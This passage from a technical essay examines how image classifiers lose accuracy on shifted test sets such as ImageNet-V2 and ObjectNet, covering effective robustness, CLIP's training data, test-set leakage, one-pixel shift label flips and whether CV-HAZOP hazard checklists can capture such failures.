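Here A is a share between 0 and 1, and w and b are the slope and height of the fitted line. ResNet-50's odds, meaning the number of right answers for every wrong one, fell from 3.2 on the old pictures to 1.7 on the new ones. For PNASNet, one of the best networks of 2018, the odds fell from 4.8 to 2.6. Both networks kept about 54% of their odds, although their accuracies on the old pictures differ by almost seven points.

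If that share holds for better networks, the drop will shrink in percentage points as accuracy approaches 100%, but mistakes will remain much more common on the new pictures than on the old ones. ResNet-50 made 1.5 times as many mistakes on the new set as on the old one, and PNASNet made 1.6 times as many, so the ratio was no better for the more accurate network.

### Distance above the line

Since better networks score higher on new pictures anyway, a high score there does not show that a network copes unusually well with change. Taori, Dave and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that allows for accuracy on the old pictures. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), they define effective robustness as

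$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

where β is the line fitted to ordinary networks. They give an example with two invented networks. One falls from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the new pictures, but Recht and colleagues' line gives 68.6% for the first network and 79.7% for the second. Their effective robustness is therefore +6.4 and −3.7 points.

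A technique can raise effective robustness just by making a network worse on the old pictures. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much the technique changes a given network's accuracy on the new pictures. A useful technique should improve both measures.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluates 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions. Of these networks, 78 had ordinary training on ImageNet and 86 used a technique meant to make them robust, such as training on distorted pictures. For the ordinary networks, a line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on the new one accounted for almost all the variation on ImageNet-V2 (r² of 1.00 after rounding) and most of it on ObjectNet (r² of 0.95). The robustness techniques gave little or no effective robustness, meaning accuracy above what the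 line predicts, on either test set.

They also compared the networks' tolerance to synthetic corruption, such as added noise, blur or simulated fog, with their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Excluding ordinary networks, the correlation was only 0.24. For tolerance to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes chosen to fool a network, it was −0.05. Tolerance to some individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on new test sets better than average tolerance across corruptions did. But training on brighter or blurrier pictures did not produce substantial effective robustness on those test sets, so the correlation is probably not causal.

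Only larger and more varied training sets improved effective robustness, and not always. On ImageNet-V2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and an EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra pictures had 1.1, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million pictures had −0.2. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as a thirty-second of the whole, accuracy fell but the networks stayed on the line. More pictures of the same kind therefore raise accuracy but not effective robustness.

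### Why a line, and where it fails

It is not obvious why networks with different designs should lose accuracy in such a regular way. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, offer a simplified model. Suppose there are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each picture is a list of d numbers scattered evenly around a centre yμ with spread σ. A linear classifier gives each number a weight, collected in a list θ, and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. Its accuracy is

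$$A_{\text{old}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. In the new test set, the centre becomes αμ + βΔ and the spread γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length one and α, β and γ are fixed numbers. Substituting these into the formula for accuracy gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

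The last fraction measures how far the classifier's weights happen to point along the random direction. In many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so this fraction is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 for 100,000 numbers. What remains is a straight line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every classifier. (The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale in much the same way as the logit.)

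The derivation also implies that a network can lie above the line if its earlier training data contained information about Δ, because its weights then need not be independent of the change. The regular pattern can disappear if someone chooses Δ after inspecting the networks, as in an adversarial attack. Real photographs are far more complicated than this model, so it illustrates how such a line could arise but doesn't prove that ImageNet-V2 works this way.

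Miller and colleagues then checked the pattern on more than 3,000 trained models.

| Old pictures | New pictures | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 |
| Satellite photographs, 2002 to 2013 | The same task, 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | With simulated fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | With changed brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | With Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

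The same noise result improved to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the pictures, as their theory predicts. Accuracy on clean pictures thus predicts performance well in simulated fog but poorly with plain noise, so it can't replace a noise test.

The relation failed more seriously for tissue slides, where the networks classified small patches of tissue by whether they contained a tumour. Among networks with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. A new hospital could not have used the test scores to tell which of these networks would fail on its slides. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread in accuracy but didn't remove it.

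*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong training labels combined with many irrelevant features can even make accuracy on new pictures fall as accuracy on old ones rises. Plausibly, a network fits the wrong labels by using details unrelated to the class, and these details mislead it once the pictures change. ImageNet has many wrong labels, but accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rises almost perfectly linearly with accuracy on the original test set, which suggests that the other conditions for a reversal are missing there.

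The way researchers choose pictures can also make the relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on a new test set less linear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while above that level each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Later networks improved quickly because the pictures were hard mainly for one kind of network.

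Fitting a line for a new site requires labelled pictures from it, which may be expensive. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) explores using the rate at which pairs of networks agree on old and new pictures as a guide instead, which can be measured without labels.

### CLIP and the effect of training data

CLIP was the first widely studied model to rise far above the line. It consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web to give each picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short texts naming the classes and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

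*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot classification shrank the accuracy gap between ImageNet and seven natural shifts by up to 75%. On ImageNet-V2 the drop was about 6 points instead of the usual 12. The best CLIP model scored about 76% on ImageNet, so it would score near 70% on ImageNet-V2, about six points above the line.

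CLIP lost most of this advantage when its developers adapted it to ImageNet. They kept CLIP's internal features and trained a final layer on ImageNet's labels, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%. Average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, with a gain on ImageNet-V2 but a 3.8-point drop on ObjectNet. An engineer who adapts such a network to a labelled collection could therefore improve its test score while making it worse at recognising objects in unusual poses.

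The 2021 paper's title suggests that learning from language was the cause. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs, then trained one network on these photographs with the captions and another on the same photographs with the usual labels. The two networks lay on roughly the same line, so captions alone gave no extra robustness.

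Fang and colleagues also ran the opposite test on 15 million captioned photographs from YFCC, a public Flickr collection. They trained a network on the pictures without text, then taught it ImageNet's classes using labels found by searching the captions for class names. This network used no language model, yet it roughly matched one trained with CLIP on the same photographs. The researchers conclude that the variety of the training pictures explains the gain, and that captions help only indirectly, by letting developers collect varied pictures without paying people to label them.

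The caption experiment on ImageNet is limited evidence because its best network scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNet-V2, and captions might help only stronger networks. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that captions do help, contrary to the experiment's conclusion. Both sides agree that networks like CLIP do much better on these test sets than earlier networks with the same ImageNet accuracy.

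### Which test set counts as the old one

Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on a shifted test set exceeds what its accuracy on a standard test set predicts, so it depends on which standard test set is used. The ImageNet validation images resemble the training data of a network trained on ImageNet more closely than that of a network trained on captioned web images. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that using ImageNet alone as the standard test set therefore overstates the effective robustness of the caption-trained network.

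One comparison covered 36 networks trained on ImageNet and 13 trained on YFCC, with ImageNet-V2 as the new test set. Among networks with similar accuracy on ImageNet, those trained on YFCC mostly did better on ImageNet-V2, but the order reversed when networks were matched by accuracy on a held-out sample of YFCC. Each group looked more robust when the reference test set came from the other group's training source.

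Their remedy uses both references at once and fits a plane instead of a line:

$$\mathrm{logit}(A_{\text{new}}) \approx w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(A_1) + w_2\,\mathrm{logit}(A_2) + b$$

where A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies on the two reference sets. The networks then lay close to one plane. A parallel test, with networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, gives an idea of the size of the change. Measured against CIFAR-10 alone, the ImageNet networks had an effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set. Measured against both references, they had 0.6.

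CLIP's drop may thus be small largely because CLIP has no special advantage on ImageNet to lose. That is a fair objection to the claim that CLIP's training method makes networks robust in general. But it doesn't change CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-V2, and a buyer choosing between two networks with 76% accuracy on ImageNet should still prefer the one with 70% on the new pictures to the one with 64%.

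The term "effective robustness" has also become ambiguous. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) uses it for accuracy on the new test set divided by accuracy on the original. Two ordinary networks that lie exactly on Recht and colleagues' line, with original accuracies of 60% and 85%, have ratios of 0.77 and 0.87, although neither is more robust than its accuracy predicts. In Ponnock's experiments, the ratio rose as training continued, while the distance from the line fell.

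### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) has the most detailed recent figures for ImageNet-V2. They tested a mid-sized CLIP network from 2021 with 23 methods that adjust the network or its answers during use, without labels. Among these methods, TPS shifts the text vector of each class, and OnZeta estimates how common each class is from earlier predictions. The table compares their results with those of two older networks and with the value that the 2019 line gives for each.

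| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Drop (points) | Distance from the line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 63.3% | 12.8 | −1.0 |
| PNASNet, large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | +0.4 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 66.7% | 60.9% | 5.9 | +7.0 |
| CLIP with TPS | 70.3% | 64.0% | 6.3 | +6.2 |
| CLIP with OnZeta | 71.1% | 63.3% | 7.8 | +4.6 |

Accuracy still dropped by 5 to 8 points with all 23 methods. The methods with the best ImageNet scores gained less on ImageNet-V2, so they moved back towards the line, as CLIP did when its developers adapted it to ImageNet's labels.

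Much stronger networks now exist. *MoE-ViE* (2026) lists five large vision networks that score between 86.4% and 88.9% on ImageNet with only a final layer trained. For a network at 88.9%, the 2019 line predicts 78% on ImageNet-V2, and the rule of thumb about odds predicts 81%. Both predictions are extrapolations, and the networks may do better because they learned from far more varied pictures.

Accuracy on the original validation set, plotted on the line's horizontal axis, is also nearing its useful limit. By Volkov's count, about 12% of the set's labels are wrong, so a perfect classifier would score only about 88%. Networks can score higher by reproducing those mistakes, but these gains are unlikely to carry over fully to ImageNet-V2.

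The drop of 40 to 45 points that Barbu and colleagues measured on ObjectNet in 2019 is out of date for caption-trained networks. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) places CLIP well above the line on an average of five shifted sets that includes ObjectNet. If the 75% reduction reported for CLIP applied fully to ObjectNet, the drop would be about 10 points. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports state-of-the-art zero-shot accuracy on a wide variety of benchmarks and includes ObjectNet among its robustness tests. Such tests normally use only the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet.

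Comparisons from 2026 often omit ObjectNet. Huang and colleagues, Ponnock and *IronViT* (2026) all use ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and two collections of drawings and artistic renditions. In *IronViT*, two caption-trained networks, PE-Core (from *Perception Encoder*) and SigLIP2, have the highest zero-shot average over these sets and ImageNet. Such an average can rise because accuracy on drawings improves, even if the drop on ordinary photographs stays the same.

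General-purpose models still lose accuracy when the pictures change, at least in visual reasoning. *AdaLoop* (2026) tests them on 24 tasks, such as counting points and completing jigsaws, using a set of familiar questions and a second set that departs from it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the first set and 80.6% on the second, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and 73.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 71.3% and 48.7%. The more accurate models lost less, as on ImageNet-V2. But these models answered without training on the tasks, so their scores may have dropped only because the second set is harder.

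### Test pictures in the training data

Both test sets are public, and the training data of a network trained on billions of web pictures may include some of their images. ImageNet-V2 is more exposed, because its photographs had been on Flickr for years before the test set existed. Their captions are also likely to name the correct class. Fang and colleagues found the class name in the Flickr text of 94% of the ImageNet photographs they traced, and Recht and colleagues found the ImageNet-V2 photographs by searching for class names.

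*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports a search of CLIP's training data for near-copies of the pictures in 35 test collections, and compares accuracy on the copied and uncopied pictures. The median overlap was 2.2%. This overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points, and the largest gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. The search found no overlap with ObjectNet, whose pictures were newer than the training data. CLIP's good results on ObjectNet therefore can't come from memorizing its pictures, but the same can't be assumed of networks trained on later web data.

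Simple arithmetic shows how much copying it would take to produce CLIP's smaller drop. Suppose a network always gets memorised pictures right, and that they make up a share c of the test set. Its accuracy then rises from A to

$$A' = c + (1-c)A$$

If a model has memorised the same share c of the old and new pictures, the drop between them is multiplied by 1 − c, so halving it would require memorising half of both sets. If only ImageNet-V2 had leaked, raising a score from 64% to 70% would require memorising 6/36, or 17%, of its pictures. Both shares are far above the median overlap that CLIP's developers found. Their detector could have missed copies, because nobody can check 400 million pictures by hand, but it would have to have missed most of them for leakage to explain gains this large.

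This reasoning applies to one network from 2021. Companies rarely publish the training data of their newest models, so outsiders cannot repeat the check on them. Photographs taken after a model's training ended would avoid the problem.

### Accuracy and flips

Shifman and Weiss found that more accurate networks also tend to change their labels less often when the crop moves. Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern in video, where the small changes are natural. They took a frame from each clip and measured worst-case accuracy over that frame and the ten frames on either side, which look nearly the same to a person. This worst-case accuracy rose linearly with accuracy on the single frame.

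Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks lay above that line, by 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. But they were so much less accurate to begin with that ordinary training still gave ResNet-50 a better worst-case score, by 8.5 and 0.7 points on average. The EfficientNet trained on 300 million extra pictures was the exception, combining high accuracy with an effective robustness of 2.4 and 7.4 points.

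Caption training roughly halved the drop on ImageNet-V2 but has not had the same effect on flips. OpenCLIP, a network of the same type as CLIP, flipped about as often as ResNet50. This is plausible because the two problems have different causes. Varied training pictures teach a network what more kinds of teapot look like, but they don't change its subsampling. A good score on a new test set therefore does not show that a network will give steady answers when its camera shakes.

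## Hazards defined as physical deviations

Test scores don't reveal all of a classifier's weaknesses, so an engineer needs another way to anticipate where it will fail. One way is to list, before any testing, the physical conditions that make pictures difficult. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) drew up such a list in *CV-HAZOP* by combining guide words with the parameters of a general camera system. Their method works well for ObjectNet's rotated chair. It can also describe a one-pixel shift, but the description does little to help an analyst find the pictures whose predicted labels change. An analyst could list almost no physical deviations to account for the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2.

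### How the checklist works

Zendel and colleagues treat vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or water, meets one or more objects and reaches the observer, which includes the lens, the sensor and any image preprocessing. An algorithm then extracts information from the resulting image. Anything that causes information to be lost along this path counts as a hazard, and the analyst assigns it to the place where the loss first occurs.

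The path has seven locations: light sources, the medium, the object, objects (for interactions between several of them), the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters. The medium's parameters are transparency, colour spectrum, texture, particles, and wave properties such as polarization.

The team used the seven standard guide words and added ten for space and time. For example, "where else" means an unexpected position or direction, and "spatial periodic" means a pattern that repeats regularly across the scene. Combining 52 parameters with 17 guide words gives 884 pairs. Some pairs had several meanings and others had none, and the result was 947 distinct entries. At least three of the researchers worked through each location, and Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the whole analysis took nine experts a year. The version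 now online has 1,470 entries, according to Zendel's *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023).

One entry has the light source as its location, intensity as its parameter and "more" as its guide word, meaning that the source shines more strongly than expected. The consequence is too much light in the scene, and the hazard is overexposure of the lit objects. An engineer can test for this by photographing an object under a bright lamp.

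That entry does not depend on the program that will process the picture. Zendel and colleagues wanted a list that would apply to many vision programs and provide an independent count of the difficulties in a test set. If a hazard is missing from the test pictures, its entry serves as an informal specification for a new picture.

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* that different analysts can read the same general entry in considerably different ways. To address this, they rewrite the list for each task, stating as precisely as possible what a test picture must show.

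### How well the entries predict difficulty

Zendel and colleagues applied the 2015 list to stereo vision, in which a program estimates distance by finding the same point in pictures from two cameras. Six experts kept 289 of the 947 entries. They set aside 552 as irrelevant to the task and 106 because they could not tell from the test pictures alone whether the hazard was present.

The experts then looked for each remaining hazard in three widely used test sets. Two collections of indoor scenes, Middlebury 2006 and Middlebury 2014, contained 34 and 57 of the hazards. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, contained 76, which is still only about a quarter of the list.

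To see whether the hazards led to more errors, the experts outlined the affected areas and ran six stereo programs on the pictures. They counted a point as wrong if the program's match was off by more than two pixels. Every program on every test set made errors more often inside the outlines than in the picture as a whole, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23 (median about 1.6). Randomly placed boxes of the same size had roughly the same error rate as the whole picture, so the small size of the outlined areas does not explain the result.

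The KITTI figures are less reliable because the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances also failed on reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces. The researchers could therefore score only 37% of the points inside the outlines, compared with 46% overall.

The experiment is good evidence that the listed conditions are difficult, but it does not measure how many difficult conditions are missing from the list. Measuring that would require starting from cases where programs fail and counting how many match an entry.

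### Four failures written as entries

The table applies the same format to four failures of image classifiers. The locations and guide words come from CV-HAZOP, while direction, distance and orientation are physical quantities chosen for the trial.

| Failure | Location, parameter, guide word | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel crop shift | Optics and mechanics, direction, "where else" | The camera points slightly away from its intended direction | The scene moves by one pixel and a new column of pixels enters | The classifier changes its label |
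| One-pixel rescaling | Object, distance, "close" | The object is slightly nearer than expected | The object looks 1% larger | The classifier changes its label |
| ImageNet-V2 drop | No location, no parameter, "other than" | The photographs come from a new search of the same website | People agree less often on what the photographs show | The classifier makes more mistakes |
| ObjectNet's rotated chair | Object, orientation, "where else" | The chair lies on its back | The camera records the legs and the underside of the seat | The classifier does not recognise the chair |

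The entry about the chair is as useful as the one about light, because an engineer can measure the deviation it describes and produce a test picture by tipping a chair over. ObjectNet's instructions to its photographers, which specify fixed sets of rotations, camera positions and rooms, amount to a short list of such entries.

The crop shift also has a physical meaning, which is easier to judge as an angle. For an ordinary lens with a horizontal field of view φ and a picture W pixels wide, a turn that moves the centre of the picture by one pixel has the size

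$$\alpha = \arctan\!\left(\frac{2\tan(\varphi/2)}{W}\right)$$

With a 90-degree lens and a frame 1,920 pixels across, α is the arctangent of 1/960, or about 0.06 degrees. Once software reduces the frame to 224 pixels across, α becomes the arctangent of 1/112, or about 0.5 degrees. If the camera sits at the end of a 10-centimetre bracket, that end has to move sideways by 0.9 millimetres to turn the camera 0.5 degrees.

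The exact angle depends on how the software prepares the picture. The standard procedure resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and then crops to 224, which gives about 0.25 degrees per pixel for a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. A turn of 0.06 degrees moves the original frame by one pixel but the cropped version by only about a quarter of a pixel. Most published tests of one-pixel shifts therefore correspond to a turn of a few tenths of a degree, which an engineer could measure with ordinary tools.

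Rescaling also corresponds to a physical change. If the image of an object grows from 100 to 101 pixels across, the object has come about 1% nearer, for example from 10 metres to 9.9.

Both entries are therefore easy to write, but an analyst would probably cross them out because their consequences don't look harmful. Zendel (2023) explains that hazards in this work are mostly reductions in the quality of the sensor data, and the shifted picture is as sharp and well lit as the original. The 2017 study by Zendel and colleagues also recommends test pictures in which the difficult area is large enough to matter, such as 1/64 of the picture, whereas the column that a one-pixel shift brings into view is only 1/224 of the picture.

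### The argument that the checklist is incomplete

The trial entries suggest an argument against relying on a list of this kind:

1. Each entry names a physical parameter and a direction in which it can depart from what the designers intended.
2. An entry guides testing only if failures become more common as the departure grows, or begin at some value of it.
3. Whether a small shift flips a label depends on the picture and on where the network's sampling grid falls, and the flips occur during normal operation.
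4. The ImageNet-V2 drop has no named physical parameter.

Therefore the list is incomplete.

Taken literally, the conclusion is uncontroversial. Zendel and colleagues aim for an exhaustive checklist, but they write that theirs is not final and that they will add what they learn from systems in use. The argument is interesting only if it supports a stronger conclusion, that adding more entries of the same kind would never cover these failures. Whether it does depends on whether the four statements are true.

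### Entries for the algorithm

Not every entry is physical. Zendel and colleagues' parameters cover both physical and operational aspects, and the algorithm is one of the seven locations. Their experts found a meaning for every pairing of an algorithm parameter with a basic guide word, so the algorithm is a substantial part of the list.

Their model also includes the sampling theorem, with the comment that sampling artefacts cause a loss of information. Because preparing the picture counts as part of the observer, an analyst could write an entry for software that shrinks a large frame by reading too few of its pixels. This entry would not depend on the classifier, and she could test it with a finely striped shirt.

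Subsampling inside the network belongs to the algorithm, and "spatial periodic" fits it well because the disturbance from a shift repeats at regular intervals. Zendel and colleagues, who published their list three years before Azulay and Weiss measured the flips, give rounding errors and integration as examples of losses in the algorithm. The method has a place for subsampling, but an analyst must already know about aliasing to write the entry.

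Even with a correct entry about subsampling, an engineer could not predict her network's flip rate, because nearly every practical network subsamples and flip rates still differ widely. She would have to measure the rate for her own network, and the result would no longer be independent of the algorithm.

Defining a hazard as a loss of information is also awkward here. A network with a stride of two discards half the positions along each side of its feature map wherever the camera points. A shift changes only which details are discarded, so an analyst could not identify a point at which the loss begins.

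### Does failure grow with the deviation?

Weather is the easiest case for checking the claim that an entry is useful only if failure grows with the deviation or begins at some value. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) made pictures in which a change such as snowfall increases in steps. They used a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures from text. For each ImageNet class and each change, they trained a small adjustable addition to the model, so turning up the one for snow adds more snow. They kept the addition switched off during the early steps of generation, which fix the picture's layout, so that the object would keep its shape.

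The published set has 14 changes of weather and style, each at five strengths, and the researchers tested more than 40 classifiers on them. For each picture X and its class c, they define the failure point as the smallest strength at which the classifier f gives a wrong label:

$$s = \min\{S \in \mathbb{R} \mid f(X(S)) \neq c\}$$

The measure suits an engineer who wants to know how much snow her system can tolerate. But the ranking of the classifiers could vary with both the kind of change and its strength, so she could not choose a classifier from an entry that read "more snow" with no amount. A checklist that is independent of the algorithm could not specify the amount, because the failure point depends on the classifier.

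Graded pictures are useful only if the object is still recognisable. At high strengths, the generator sometimes altered a picture so much that it no longer showed its class. Dünkel and colleagues labelled a sample by hand and built an automatic filter, which removed 88% of these spoiled pictures and 12% of the good ones. An earlier method removed 90% of the spoiled pictures but also 36% of the good ones. The good pictures it removed were often hard to classify, so removing them made ResNet-50 look more tolerant than it was.

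The failure point records only the first failure, and a classifier could recover at a greater strength. The share of pictures that have failed by each strength can therefore never decrease as strength rises, so it can't show by itself that stronger changes are more harmful. Some pictures also fail with no change at all. In a check on 100 classes, ResNet-50 classified only 74% of the generated pictures correctly without snow or any other change.

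CNS-Bench does not include camera movement, but the earlier results on shifts allow a comparison. DINOv2's flip rate less than doubled when random crop shifts grew from one pixel to nine, and half-pixel cyclic shifts were no safer than whole-pixel ones for XCiT.

Shift flips therefore grow weakly and have no clear starting value, as the argument claims. However, the requirement is too strict, because entries for rotation and blur are useful even though more of either is not always worse. Abbas and Deny found that networks did worst when objects were rotated by around 90 degrees rather than upside down. In the InternVL models, glass blur did more damage at its lowest strength than at its highest.

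A better requirement is that an engineer can learn something about neighbouring values from a test at one value. This is closer to the reasoning behind the checklist. Zendel and colleagues observe that nobody can test every picture, so testers need to sort pictures into groups and test one from each. A chair photographed at 90 degrees probably represents chairs at 85 and 95 degrees fairly well. But a classifier may give different labels to two frames that differ by a one-pixel shift, even though any physical description would put them in the same group.

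The effect on testing is easy to calculate. The 2017 study describes the usual goal of analysing a test set as finding at least one example picture for each entry. If the chance that a picture reveals a flip is p, and the pictures are independent, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

By Shifman and Weiss's figures for DINOv2, one random one-pixel shift changes the predicted label of a picture with probability 0.024, so an engineer would need 124 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. If the engineer tries all eight neighbouring positions for each picture, the probability rises to 0.066 and the number of pictures needed falls to 44. Either way, testing a single picture would miss the problem more than nine times out of ten. A hazard entry for one-pixel shifts can still guide testing if it specifies a sample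 of pictures and shifts and an acceptable rate of label changes. Such an entry would be more like a quality check on a production line than like the entry about bright light.

### Flips in normal operation

A hazard and operability study defines deviations relative to what the designers intended. A camera bolted to a wall has an intended direction, so a turn of half a degree is technically a deviation. For a camera on a moving robot, no direction is more correct than those close to it. If the classifier is right in one position and wrong in the next, the error appears or disappears depending on which way the robot moves, so neither position can be called the deviation.

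The way engineers divide up operating conditions makes such errors hard to notice. In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018) analysed a driverless vehicle that follows road workers along the hard shoulder of a motorway. They classed weather, road width and curvature each as valid or invalid, and the vehicle's speed as one of three values. They kept these categories coarse because a very detailed scene is improbable. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, a less probable scene gets a lower exposure rating, which can lead to weaker safety requirements.

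A label flip occurs for a particular scene viewed from a particular position, so describing it requires specifying both. Any one such combination may never occur in the vehicle's lifetime, but together they are common, even for a fairly stable network like DINOv2. An analyst who rates the combinations one by one will give each a negligible exposure, and one who uses the coarse categories will put them all under "valid". The analyst needs to rate them together, as a single hazard with a measured frequency.

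#### Flips between similar classes

One reason to worry less is that many flips may join classes that a machine can treat alike. ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog, and a delivery robot need not care which breed is in front of it. Suppose an engineer merges the labels into broader groups, with a function g that gives each label its group. Whenever the group changes, the label must have changed too:

$$g(f(T_\Delta x)) \neq g(f(x)) \;\Rightarrow\; f(T_\Delta x) \neq f(x)$$

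Merging classes can therefore remove flips but never add any, so the rates measured on ImageNet's 1,000 classes are upper limits for the same network with broader classes. The size of the reduction depends on how the classes are grouped. If the groups are "dog" and "other animal", a flip between two terriers disappears, but a flip between a wolf and a husky remains and may matter a great deal.

Limiting a model to a few possible answers does not necessarily make its answers stable, however. Shifts changed the replies even to yes-or-no questions in the vision-language models that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested. An engineer should therefore measure the flip rate on the labels that the machine will use.

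#### Averaging over frames

A machine that processes video can also take a majority vote over its classifications of successive frames. Suppose that, for a particular scene, the classifier is wrong at a third of the nearby camera positions, and that each frame is taken from one of the nearby positions at random. A majority vote over five frames is then wrong 21% of the time, and a vote over fifteen frames is wrong 9% of the time.

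Those figures assume independent errors, but successive frames usually come from nearly the same position. If any two frames have a correlation of ρ, then n frames reduce the random variation in their average as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones would. Thirty frames with a correlation of 0.1 are worth nearly eight independent frames, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about two. When a still camera records a still scene, the frames are almost identical, and voting achieves practically nothing. A slightly unsteady camera is better in this respect, since it samples more positions.

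Averaging predictions across frames therefore weakens the case for treating every flip as a hazard, especially for a vehicle whose camera image shifts several pixels between frames. It does not help a parked robot whose camera is in a position where the classifier errs, or a machine that must act on a single frame.

### A drop without a parameter

Shifts and rotations can at least be described as physical deviations, but nobody has found a physical parameter that explains the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2. Someone may still find one, but until then an analyst can't include it in a list of hazards.

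Part of the drop does fit the checklist. More of the photographs in ImageNet-V2 contain several objects with classes of their own, and CV-HAZOP covers this with a location for interactions between objects and the guide word "as well as". But whether a second object causes errors depends on the classifier's list of classes, which a checklist independent of the algorithm can't include.

The checklist also has entries about training data, provided that a physical quantity separates the old scenes from the new. Entry 30 in *Our Annotaed Verison of CV HAZOP Checklist*, a copy with added notes, combines the position of a light source with "where else". The hazard is that the new position will reduce the detection rate of an algorithm trained on old scene data. As with the ImageNet-V2 drop, a program does worse on scenes unlike those it learned from. But an engineer can measure where a lamp is,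 whereas the corresponding entry for ImageNet-V2 would read "photographs of another origin", with nothing to measure in the scene.

That catch-all entry could not specify a test picture either, because no single photograph in ImageNet-V2 is an example of the hazard. Each looks ordinary, and the drop in accuracy appears only in the average. The entry could specify a collection of pictures, which need not be large. Suppose a classifier is 76% accurate on the old test set and 64% accurate at the site where the camera will work. With about 110 labelled pictures chosen at random from the site, an engineer would have roughly an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant drop at the usual 5% level. If she found one, she would know that the classifier does worse there, but not which pictures to avoid or what to change about the camera.

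## Hazard definitions that do not need a physical cause

An engineer can also define a hazard by what the classifier does, without naming anything in the scene that causes it. Published work suggests four ways: comparing the classifier with people, limiting how often its answers change, applying guide words to the data and the network, and limiting its error rate. No single one covers all of one-pixel shifts, rescaling, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. A limit on changed answers suits shifts and rescaling best, and a limit on the error rate suits the new test sets.

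### If people are unaffected, the classifier should be too

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a change to a picture that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the classifier's either. Testing this requires a measure of how much a change affects a human viewer. The paper's measure, "visual change" (Δ_v), is zero if the change is invisible or improves the picture. Otherwise it is one minus a published score that estimates how much of the visible information survives, so a value of 1 means that nothing recognisable is left.

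Experiments with people then give two thresholds. Up to t_c, people's accuracy does not fall significantly, and up to t_p, their answers stay as steady as under the mildest changes. With A for a network's accuracy and C for the share of pictures whose predicted label stays the same, the requirements are

$$A(\Delta_v \le t_c) \ge A(\text{originals}) \qquad\qquad C(\Delta_v \le t_p) \ge C(\Delta_v \le \varepsilon)$$

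where ε marks off the mildest changes. The requirement on C needs no correct labels, so an engineer can check it on unlabelled photographs.

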